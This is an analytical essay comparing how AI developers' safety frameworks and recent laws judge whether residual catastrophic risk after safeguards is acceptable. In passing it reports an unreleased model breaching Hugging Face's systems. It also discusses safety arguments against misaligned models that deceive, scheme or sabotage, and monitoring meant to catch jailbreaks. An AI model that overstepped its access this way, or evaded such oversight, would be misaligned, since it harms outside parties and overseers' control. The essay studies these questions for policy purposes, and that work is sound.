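Few of the texts explain why risk should return to an earlier level, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A capability threshold marks the point beyond which a model's risk is unacceptable without safeguards. To make deployment acceptable past that point, safeguards must bring risk back to its level at the threshold.

Much of the argument's appeal lies in consistency. Suppose the threshold corresponds to a yearly risk of 0.15%, so a developer would refuse to release an unprotected model that posed a risk of 0.3%. If it released a stronger model whose safeguards left a risk of 0.59%, it would be accepting almost twice the risk it had refused, and potential victims would have no reason to care that the second model had safeguards. The developer might still have a good reason for treating the two models differently, but it would need to explain that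 reason.

The Seoul commitments define thresholds as the points where unmitigated risk becomes intolerable, which directly supports the premise that a threshold marks the limit of acceptable risk. According to the UK government, 27 countries at the same summit agreed to work on shared thresholds, including when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks "without appropriate mitigations". Meta's current framework also fits the premise, because it treats models below its "high" level as safe to deploy without specific safeguards and models at that level as unsafe without them.

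Many thresholds, however, are early warnings. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its High threshold for AI self-improvement at the point where a model is as useful as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. OpenAI describes this as a milestone by which it must have made progress on safety and security, before more dangerous abilities arrive. Crossing the threshold triggers security controls but no limits on deployment. Anthropic, discussing models that might sabotage their developers' work, says a developer may first have to make its safety case "when the risk is merely plausible". Several developers also now treat a model as over a threshold when they cannot rule out that it is, so some models that trigger safeguards are probably less dangerous than the threshold describes.

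If thresholds are set early, before risk becomes unacceptable, returning risk to the threshold is stricter than safety requires. Suppose R0 is 0.1% and risk with the unprotected model is 1%. Returning to a threshold of 0.15% then requires safeguards that remove about 94% of the added risk. If the highest acceptable risk is 0.2%, removing about 89% would be enough.

This objection has some force, but a developer that makes it has to believe that risk becomes unacceptable at some higher level. The developer should then state that level and hold residual risk below it, which is a fixed-limit standard. Having set the threshold early doesn't justify an unspecified amount of extra risk. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Adding safeguards doesn't remove that uncertainty, and it introduces uncertainty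 about how well the safeguards work. A developer that lets residual risk rise into the margin therefore has less protection against error while facing more sources of error.

Thresholds can also be set too high. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's policy but said that its critical thresholds, and its High threshold for autonomy, seemed too high. If he was right, risk just below those thresholds was already unacceptable, and a rule that only required risk to return to that level would be too lenient.

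A rule can require a precaution without requiring it to remove all the added risk. Drivers must use headlights at night, but night driving need not be as safe as driving by day. In an early comparison of three developers' policies, METR summarised their shared commitment as one to measures that would "significantly reduce" the risk of misuse. On that reading, a developer meets the condition for deployment once it has put good safeguards in place, even if the risk stays above its earlier level.

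Several developers have promised to do more than add safeguards. The Seoul signatories promised not to deploy a model at all if they could not keep its residual risk below their thresholds, however much effort they had put into reducing it. For them, the premise holds in the strong form that the argument needs. If a developer has promised only to add safeguards, a separate argument is needed to show that a large reduction in risk is not enough. The headlights comparison helps here, because governments know from decades of accident records roughly how much extra danger they accept by allowing driving at night, while no developer has comparable records for AI-assisted catastrophes.

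### Imperfect safeguards and the benefits of release

Another objection is that no safeguard removes all of the added risk. If so, no model that adds risk could meet a rule requiring risk to return exactly to R0, but a rule requiring a return only to the threshold lets some of the added risk remain. The share that may remain shrinks as models improve, as it does under a fixed limit. With the threshold at 0.15%, safeguards may let through about 5.6% of the added risk when the unprotected model poses a risk of 1% a year, but only 1% when it poses 5%.

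A developer that cannot build filters that good can restrict who uses the model, as OpenAI's 2023 rule allowed. If access limits keep out nine of every ten would-be attackers, the added risk of the 5% model falls from 4.9 percentage points to 0.49, and filters that stop 90% of the rest are just enough to bring the total risk back to 0.15%. The standard would then permit a narrow release but not a public one. If the developer cannot meet the standard even with restricted access, the model stays unreleased. A return standard is meant to block such releases, so the difficulty of meeting it is not in itself an argument against it, though that difficulty may make companies likely to abandon the standard under commercial pressure.

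The objection from benefits is more fundamental because it challenges the unstated assumption that the acceptable level of risk is the same for every model. A more capable model may also do more good. OpenAI notes that the biological capabilities it worries about can also lead to discoveries and cures, and a society might reasonably accept somewhat more risk in exchange for them. Meta's 2025 framework weighed benefits as well as risks for models below the critical risk level, even though it also required high-risk models to return to moderate risk.

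The Seoul commitments contain no such exception in their condition for deployment. The objection is also weaker in practice, because developers usually choose between stronger and weaker safeguards on the same model, not between releasing it and losing all of its benefits. The benefit at stake is therefore whatever the stronger safeguards would block by mistake. Developers can recover part of it by exempting vetted researchers from the filters, as Anthropic does for trusted users, though some legitimate users will never get through the vetting. If the remaining benefit is large enough to justify a higher risk, the developer can make that case openly by naming the higher level and the gain it expects in return.

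## Rules that require risk to be sufficiently minimized or acceptable

Most rules in force today require the remaining risk to be "sufficiently" small or "acceptable", rather than returned to some earlier level. They usually let the developer decide whether the risk meets that standard. An outsider can tell whether a developer has broken such a rule only if the developer set a pass mark before seeing its test results and published enough of the results to compare with it. Few of the rules require both.

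### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI presented the end of its medium ceiling in April 2025 as a tightening. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk in practice. The framework describes a procedure for this but does not define the phrase. For a model that reaches High, staff must show that they have dealt with every plausible known way a malicious user could cause severe harm. They can do so by claiming that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring works or that the people with access can be trusted.

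OpenAI gives examples of evidence that could support each claim. For robustness, it could measure how often expert attackers succeed for a given amount of effort, count the jailbreaks found in earlier deployments, or pay the public to find new ones. For monitoring, it could measure what share of harmful conversations its detectors catch and how many of their alarms are false. It could also measure how fast its staff respond, how long they take to close a newly discovered jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can open unnoticed. For access, it could check identities, stop banned users from returning under new names, and widen the group of users gradually while watching for abuse. OpenAI warns against reading these examples as a checklist.

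The claims also use terms that require judgement. Monitoring succeeds if it stops users within an "acceptable time frame" and before they reach an "unacceptable scale of harm". OpenAI has a second set of claims for a misaligned model. Staff could argue that the model cannot act alone for long enough, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that overseers would catch it, or that it lacks the permissions to do damage. The claim about values requires "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming.

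The framework's closest equivalent to a pass mark is the efficacy threshold, the test result that staff choose as good enough for each safeguard. OpenAI has not promised to publish these thresholds, though publishing them before testing would let anyone compare them with the results. The framework also does not specify when staff must set the thresholds or what happens if a safeguard misses one. For models above High, OpenAI promises to publish information about its safeguards, which it may summarise or redact.

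The people who apply this standard all answer to the same executives. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The chair has the final say within the group. The group also considers the risk that other developers' models already pose. The leadership can accept any residual risk and can decide without the group's participation, and only the board can reverse its decision.

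The group may recommend release when it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not define that word either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the greaterwrong.com forum mirror, criticizes the lack of a specified level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair for the final test, because the group could recommend release without breaking any rule whether it was 60% or 99% sure that its filters would hold.

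Other parts of the framework are easier to check. OpenAI required itself to halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra as its first Critical model, for cybersecurity, under its April 2025 framework. Outsiders could see that the update had not come first, because OpenAI had stated the order it expected.

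It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. In August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued in environments that met new security requirements. The answer depends on whether those requirements amount to a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself defines.

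### "Acceptable" in OpenAI's document for regulators

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is its official framework under California's law and its public summary for the EU. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. Under the newer framework, OpenAI will not release a model above "acceptable" risk unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk".

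Read literally, the exception could permit the release of a model whose risk was still above the acceptable level, as long as the new measures had sufficiently minimized that risk. OpenAI more likely means the two phrases as one test, in which case "sufficiently minimize" does not clarify what "acceptable" means.

The document's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage specifies how severe a harm must be to count. OpenAI writes that it also estimates the probability of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it sets no limit on that probability. A severity threshold alone cannot separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. A 1 in 10 annual chance of an attack that kills 50 people has the same severity as a 1 in 100,000 annual chance, but 10,000 times the expected deaths.

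OpenAI also promises to apply "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept residual risk. As an example, it says it treats a model as over a capability threshold when it cannot rule that out. That is a margin on the estimate of what the model can do, and it leads to safeguards sooner. With a margin on residual risk, a developer whose limit was 0.2% a year might release only models whose estimated risk was below 0.1%, in case the estimate was wrong by a factor of two. OpenAI has not set such a limit, so it cannot apply this kind of margin.

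The most useful promise in the document is that OpenAI will write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification, such as someone finding a jailbreak that works across many questions. OpenAI will update its report on a model covered by EU law if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, such as further training, new integrations or a serious incident. It will also consider an update for its most capable models every six months. An outsider who had the justification could check whether one of the conditions had occurred, even without knowing OpenAI's tolerance for risk. OpenAI promises to publish "details" of its assessments when it launches a model, but these might not include the conditions.

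Both of OpenAI's documents may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has not yet published a successor. In September it issued early guidelines for deciding whether to continue a training run, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and said it was working on a framework to codify them. These guidelines concern training and do not change the wording on release.

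### Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard

In Anthropic's policies of 2024 and 2025, by contrast, "acceptable" described the purpose of the safeguards, and a separate list of requirements determined whether a developer had done enough. The May 2025 version required the third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction.

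The deployment half of ASL-3 had seven criteria. Anthropic had to map the threats, build several layers of defence, test them with hired attackers, fix breaches quickly, monitor the system after release, set terms for trusted users who got a version with fewer safeguards, and meet the same criteria on partners' platforms. The testing criterion was central. It required Anthropic to demonstrate that threat actors with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm beyond what other available tools allowed.

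Each qualifier allowed some risk. The standard allowed occasional leaks, because only consistent extraction counted, and it allowed help that did not greatly increase an attacker's ability. "Highly unlikely" left some chance that attackers would consistently extract even help that did. British intelligence analysts use a published scale on which "highly unlikely" means a chance of roughly 10 to 20%. Anthropic gave no figure, and a reader might have assumed a much smaller one.

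Whether safeguards work "consistently" depends on how quickly monitoring stops an attacker as well as on the filters. Suppose an attacker needs ten separate pieces of help, and each request has a 50% chance of getting past the filters. If the attacker gets only one try at each piece, the chance of obtaining all ten is about 0.1%. With the same filters but monitoring slow enough to allow five tries at each, the chance is about 73%.

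Anthropic said it set no pass mark for the attack tests because of this kind of interaction. It explained in a footnote that a principled threshold would depend on factors such as the quality of its monitoring and the speed of its response to jailbreaks. It also conceded there that a model with published weights might never pass, because users could probably remove its safeguards by further training.

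The other criteria left similar gaps. Anthropic had to fix breaches promptly enough that the whole system did not "meaningfully" increase an adversary's ability to cause catastrophe. Anthropic also had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating "within the accepted risk range", but the policy did not define that range. The policy contained some numbers, but they measured effort and technical progress. For instance, Anthropic expected the security half of ASL-3 to need about 5 to 10% of its employees.

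Even so, outsiders could test part of this standard, because it described something that either happens or doesn't on a product open to the public. A researcher who repeatedly drew detailed weapons instructions from the model would have had strong evidence against Anthropic's claim to meet it. No outsider could test "sufficiently minimize" in this way. The test has practical limits, since few researchers can safely judge whether such instructions would work and Anthropic could reply that it had closed the breach quickly enough, but outsiders could still show that a claim to have met the standard was false.

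The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, and also made judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. Before going ahead, they had to tell the board, and a trust that helps choose the board's members, what they had decided, but they did not need approval from either. Anthropic had to review the safeguards at least once a year.

Anthropic also planned for a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. It promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" and set out the steps it would take. It could first use quicker measures that gave the same assurance as ASL-3, such as blocking answers on a subject, handing that subject to a weaker model or making the monitoring more sensitive. If those failed, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the capability threshold or, if the problem was inadequate security,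 delete the weights. Anthropic thought it would rarely need to withdraw a model or delete weights.

Withdrawing a model returns risk to roughly its earlier level, because customers are left with a model that never needed the safeguards. The policy therefore required a return to the earlier level of risk only as a last resort, and allowed more risk whenever Anthropic judged its safeguards good enough. Outsiders would have noticed if Anthropic had withdrawn a public model, but they could not have known that it should have withdrawn one unless it announced that it had missed the policy's standard.

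### What Google DeepMind accepts as a safety case

Google DeepMind relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. Google DeepMind (2025) defined its version as "an assessable argument" showing how the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must review and approve the argument before the model becomes generally available.

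Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026). Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of its capability levels as acceptable without further argument. Before externally releasing a model that reaches a critical level for misuse, the company must judge that its safeguards have reduced the residual risk of harm to "an acceptable level". A safety case informs that judgement.

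Google DeepMind says it will consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, which abilities and safeguards other public models have, and how often related harms have happened and how severe they were. Writers of a safety case therefore know which subjects to cover. But Google DeepMind doesn't say how much each consideration counts or what result would fail, so in practice a safety case is adequate if the company's reviewers approve it.

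The record of past harm is weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes. If a kind of attack has not happened in three years, its true rate could still be as high as about one a year, at the 95% confidence level. A safety case based on a clean record would need many more years without an attack, and the models would change several times in that period.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. It also assesses whether safeguards are proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". The acceptable level of risk can therefore be higher when reducing it further would hinder innovation more. Google DeepMind has not published a maximum level of risk like the one that applies in the British nuclear industry.

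Version 3.1 also makes it harder to infer how much risk Google DeepMind accepts. Until April, a reader could have taken the limit to be the risk posed by a model just below a critical level. The company has now added lower "tracked" levels, one for weapons and one for AI systems that might hide their behaviour, to catch "significant" harm that falls short of severe. A model between the tracked and critical levels for weapons now needs a judgement that its residual risk is acceptable too. This rule is stricter for weaker models, but the critical level no longer marks where acceptable risk ends.

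Google DeepMind is more specific about security, recommending a named level of protection for the weights of models at its critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. According to a commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this level consists of one defined by RAND, a research institute, plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. An independent auditor could check whether a company's security fits such a description. However, Google DeepMind may also proceed if it "otherwise" judges its security adequate, for example because it matches that of similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

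The commentary welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, "with limited external accountability". If Google DeepMind released a critical model without a safety case, an employee could reveal a clear breach. But no one could show in the same way that an approved safety case was inadequate, because approval is the only test of adequacy the company has set.

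### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly adopted the developers' vocabulary and added documentation requirements. The EU Code of Practice is the most detailed of these rules. For each major risk, a developer that signs it must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is appropriate. It must also leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in its assessments and for how well its safeguards might hold up. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take further measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model.

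The Code does not define an acceptable level of risk, so the developer sets the level and then judges its own model against it. Unlike a voluntary policy, the Code requires the developer to send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, where officials can disagree with it. The public generally sees only summaries.

Outsiders can at least check whether a published framework contains the required parts. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, the fourth category, and calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory". The Code requires developers to define tiers for harmful manipulation, so this appears to be a gap. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI has judged the other three risks correctly.

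Completing every part of the required document would not show that the risk was low. METR (2025) published a template that companies could adapt, based mainly on the Code and secondarily on California's law. It warned that the template might not fully comply with either, and said it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". In METR's view, then, a document modelled closely on the legal requirements could still fail to achieve their purpose.

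California's Senate Bill 53 requires less, because it does not limit how much catastrophic risk may remain. A large developer must publish how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, reviews whether they are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company, and uses outside assessors. It must also follow what it has published. The law defines catastrophic risk with the same figures as OpenAI, 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

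Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks makes vague promises easier to keep than precise ones. Suppose one developer publishes a promise to keep the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack below 0.2%, and another promises to keep it "acceptable". If both release a model with an estimated risk of 0.5%, the first has clearly broken its framework and could be fined, while the second can argue that it considered 0.5% acceptable. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, and it protects some employees who report dangers. These provisions would help if a company's private records contradicted its public account, but they don't set a risk limit when the company's framework has none.

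New York came closer to setting a legal standard for the risk itself. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it. The amended act drops the prohibition. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish frameworks, and it also requires them to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

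"Unreasonable" also calls for judgement, but a court would have made that judgement. The state could have argued that a release was unreasonable whatever the developer's committee had concluded, and rulings would have established over time how much risk was allowed. Under the amended act, an outsider can tell whether a developer has published a framework and reported incidents on time, but the act provides no basis for showing that the developer accepted too much risk unless the developer's own framework does.

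### The argument over judgement words

The best defence of words like "sufficient" is that nobody yet knows enough to replace them with a precise limit. There is no record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and a test designed for one model can be out of date for the next. OpenAI, in its guidelines on training, says that the new complexity emerging at each level of AI capability makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A precise limit could also give false comfort, since a developer might meet it while missing a danger it did not measure.

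Another reason is that threats and safeguards vary. Suppose a rule required filters to stop 98% of dangerous requests. A developer whose filters stopped 99% would pass even without monitoring, and about 1% of attempts would succeed. A second developer whose filters stopped 95% would fail, even if its monitoring caught nine in ten of the users who got through before they had learned enough to be dangerous, so that only about 0.5% of attempts succeeded. A committee that may consider the whole system could approve the second developer, whose system is safer. The rule would also make no sense for an AI system that might sabotage its developer's research, because that threat involves no malicious users.

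Attackers also adapt. If a developer must block a fixed set of known jailbreaks, it can train its filters on that set and raise its score without doing much to stop attackers who use new ones. A test result from March is weak evidence about a technique invented in June. A committee that must decide whether safeguards are sufficient can consider the new technique immediately, whereas one that only has to confirm a score might regard its work as done.

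Critics of words like "sufficient" and "acceptable" have a simpler complaint, that the people who decide can set the bar after seeing the result. A developer's safeguards might stop 95% of attacks on its first dangerous model, 92% on the second and 88% on the third. Each time, with the launch date near, the committee could find the safeguards sufficient and comply with the rule. This could happen without bad faith, because people who have spent months preparing a release tend to see the result as good enough. An outsider who saw only the three conclusions could not tell that the standard had fallen.

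Words that call for judgement, such as "reasonable" or "acceptable", work better in other fields because someone other than the person they constrain applies them. Courts decide whether a driver took reasonable care after hearing from the person the driver injured, and they publish their reasons. At the AI developers described here, the executives who decide whether risk is sufficiently low also run the business that profits from the release. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who advise these executives are either appointed by them or are executives themselves. A board can overrule the executives, but it is part of the same company.

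Developers have strong reasons to use judgement in choosing evidence, but much weaker reasons to wait until after testing to set the bar. A developer can look at its whole system, pick tests suited to the threat, and still write down before testing which results would stop the release. If a new jailbreak appears later, it can raise the bar and explain why. OpenAI's efficacy thresholds and Anthropic's 2025 promise to specify its monitoring evidence in advance are partial versions of this. The missing step is for the developer to file those criteria, before testing begins, with someone who can compare them with the results, such as an auditor or regulator. Some details would have to stay confidential, since a full account of what the safeguards catch would help attackers, but the developer can limit who sees the criteria and still write them before testing.

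## Rules that weigh risk against other developers' models and against benefits

A developer that fixed its release criteria before testing might still want to relax them if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Some policies allow this by accepting higher residual risk when other developers already impose that risk. These policies are partly comparative standards, which judge a model against its rivals. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and rewrote its whole policy around the problem of less careful competitors.

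### Clauses for relaxing safeguards when a rival has none

When METR first proposed conditional scaling policies in 2023, it suggested an exception because it worried that careful developers would slow down while careless ones raced ahead. Under the exception, quoted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a developer could continue building larger models if it believed that other developers posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the proposal and later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

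Anthropic's first policy had a narrow version of this exception. According to Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, although the condition was in a footnote.

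In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause for cases where another company develops or releases a system that reaches one of OpenAI's High or Critical thresholds without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a system could raise the world's baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support the claim that they are.

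The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents one kind of race to the bottom. Suppose two developers adopt the clause, and their safeguards remove 98% and 50% of the risk their models would add. The more careful developer could drop to 60%, but the other could not then drop to 40%, because that would make it less protective than its rival. The decline therefore stops just above the level of the least careful developer. That level could be very low, because a company with no such policy can set it.

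Whether weakening OpenAI's safeguards would increase overall risk depends on how attackers choose between models. Suppose the risk without either model is 0.1% a year, each model would add 4.9 percentage points without safeguards, and the rival's safeguards remove half of its share. If OpenAI's safeguards remove 98% of its model's share, the total is about 2.6%. If every attacker would use the rival's model anyway, OpenAI could lower that 98% to 60% and the total would hardly change. If the two models attract different attackers, the same reduction would raise the total to about 4.5%. OpenAI does not explain in its framework how it would tell these cases apart.

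Meta built the comparison into a capability threshold. Its 2025 framework reserved the critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario ending in catastrophe. If a rival's model could already enable the same scenario, a reader could conclude that Meta's model did not uniquely enable it and so was not critical, however dangerous it was. OpenAI's clause at least requires the company to announce that it is lowering its safeguards, whereas under Meta's test the model might never have needed the strictest safeguards, so Meta would have had nothing to announce. Meta's current framework avoids this problem by comparing its models with a world that has no general-purpose AI.

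### Anthropic's split between company plans and industry recommendations

Before 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did, apart from the exception in the footnote. Version 3 replaced that commitment with separate lists of company plans and industry recommendations. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently in July 2026, but has kept the two lists separate.

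| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do by itself | What Anthropic recommends for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or stronger ones | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
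| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | Argue convincingly that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, and improve its tests of models and safeguards | Argue convincingly that state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves will not cause catastrophe |

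The two columns are similar for known weapons and for misaligned AI, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations. They differ more for the other two thresholds, where the recommendations would probably require security at about Level 4 on RAND's scale. Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against state-level adversaries stealing the weights. Anthropic plans to work towards stronger security but has not promised to reach that level before it goes ahead.

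Anthropic can also change its own plans. It sets out many of them in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists goals that it met early, postponed or retired. Anthropic's automated system for finding jailbreaks matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, well before the January 2027 deadline. But Anthropic postponed a study of extreme security measures from May to September 2026 to free resources for other security work. In October it retired a goal of checking its models and training data against its published principles for how the models should behave. Anthropic reported that it had tested its arguments about the models' behaviour less extensively than intended, and that it had stopped routine checks of training data because they found nothing that existing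 reviews had missed.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and benefits in a Risk Report

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems.

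If Anthropic concludes that AI systems across the industry pose a high absolute risk, and its case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, it must also describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of its competitors and how the comparison affected its judgement. It must set out the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

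If the comparison plays a "major role" in the decision, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board's members, must both explicitly approve it. This is a stronger check than the 2025 policy's requirement to inform them. But Anthropic does not define "major role", so executives could avoid needing this approval by describing the comparison as a minor consideration.

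The benefits test is looser. Anthropic must explain "whether, and if so why" it believes that benefits justify the risks, but the policy does not state what happens if they do not, or set a maximum risk that no benefit could justify. Suppose that a model adds 0.09 percentage points to the yearly probability of an attack that would kill a million people. That is 900 expected deaths a year, so the model passes a simple comparison if it speeds up medical research enough to save 2,000 lives a year. A successor that adds 0.49 points causes 4,900 expected deaths a year and passes if it saves 5,000 lives. The permitted risk rises with the expected benefit, and a developer may estimate both poorly.

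A developer that counts only the risk its model adds beyond competitors' models should also count only the benefit it adds. If attackers could get the same help from a competitor's model, medical researchers could probably get much of the same help there too. The remaining benefit may be mostly the value of having that particular company at the frontier. Anthropic's list of benefits to consider includes its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Those benefits could be real, but they are hard to measure, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in rating them highly.

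### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the policy describes two situations in which Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment as needed. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research.

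If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more costly, but it would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

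The appendix does not require a delay in the situation that most resembles a race, where two competitors are close behind and one has weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic neither has a clear lead nor faces only careful rivals. Anthropic also expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Karnofsky describes this part of the policy as a signal of intentions, with small upsides and downsides. He opposed a stricter rule under which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence of its competitors' safeguards, because that rule could force a costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea.

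These conditions may soon matter. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The commitment to delay covers highly capable models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but Anthropic did not specify in the investor document which models it expects to qualify or when. It says it is still evaluating the implications.

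In April, Anthropic clarified that it may also pause when the policy does not require it to. It did so on November 30, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### The argument against promising to act alone

Anthropic's case for version 3 starts from the premise that the total risk from AI depends on what all the leading developers do. If one pauses alone, the total barely falls, because the others continue. The developer that pauses also loses influence and the ability to do safety research at the frontier, while the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic concludes that a developer should not promise in advance to keep its own risk at an acceptable level regardless of what others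 do. In July 2026 it wrote that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Total risk depends on every developer, and how much it would fall if only one paused depends on the threat. For misuse, a lone pause would plausibly make little difference if attackers could easily switch to another developer's model. The risks of losing control of AI roughly add up across developers, so if four developers carried equal risks, a pause by one would remove about a quarter of the total, or less if the other three sped up in response.

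Karnofsky expects that if one company paused, its rivals would speed up. He argues that some companies not far behind the frontier would see the pause as an opportunity, and that it would probably help rivals raise money and recruit. He also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose that everyone slow down. He thinks a company that paused unilaterally in the current political climate would look "deluded and over-alarmist".

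His reason is that a developer may become unable to show that its model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". In biology, for example, its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, which also left the question open. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

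In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how a developer can influence its competitors. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Amodei says this works better for a leading company, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The concession weakens the case against pausing, because a developer that pauses loses influence but also stops speeding up the race.

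The argument is also stronger against pausing development than against delaying a release. A company that stops training frontier models soon has none to use for frontier safety research. A company that withholds a finished model until its filters improve loses revenue that would pay for later research, but its staff can still study the model. Anthropic's release pause in November shows that a leading developer can accept that loss, at least for a time. A developer could therefore agree with Anthropic about unilateral pauses in development and still promise not to release a model until its residual risk was below a stated level.

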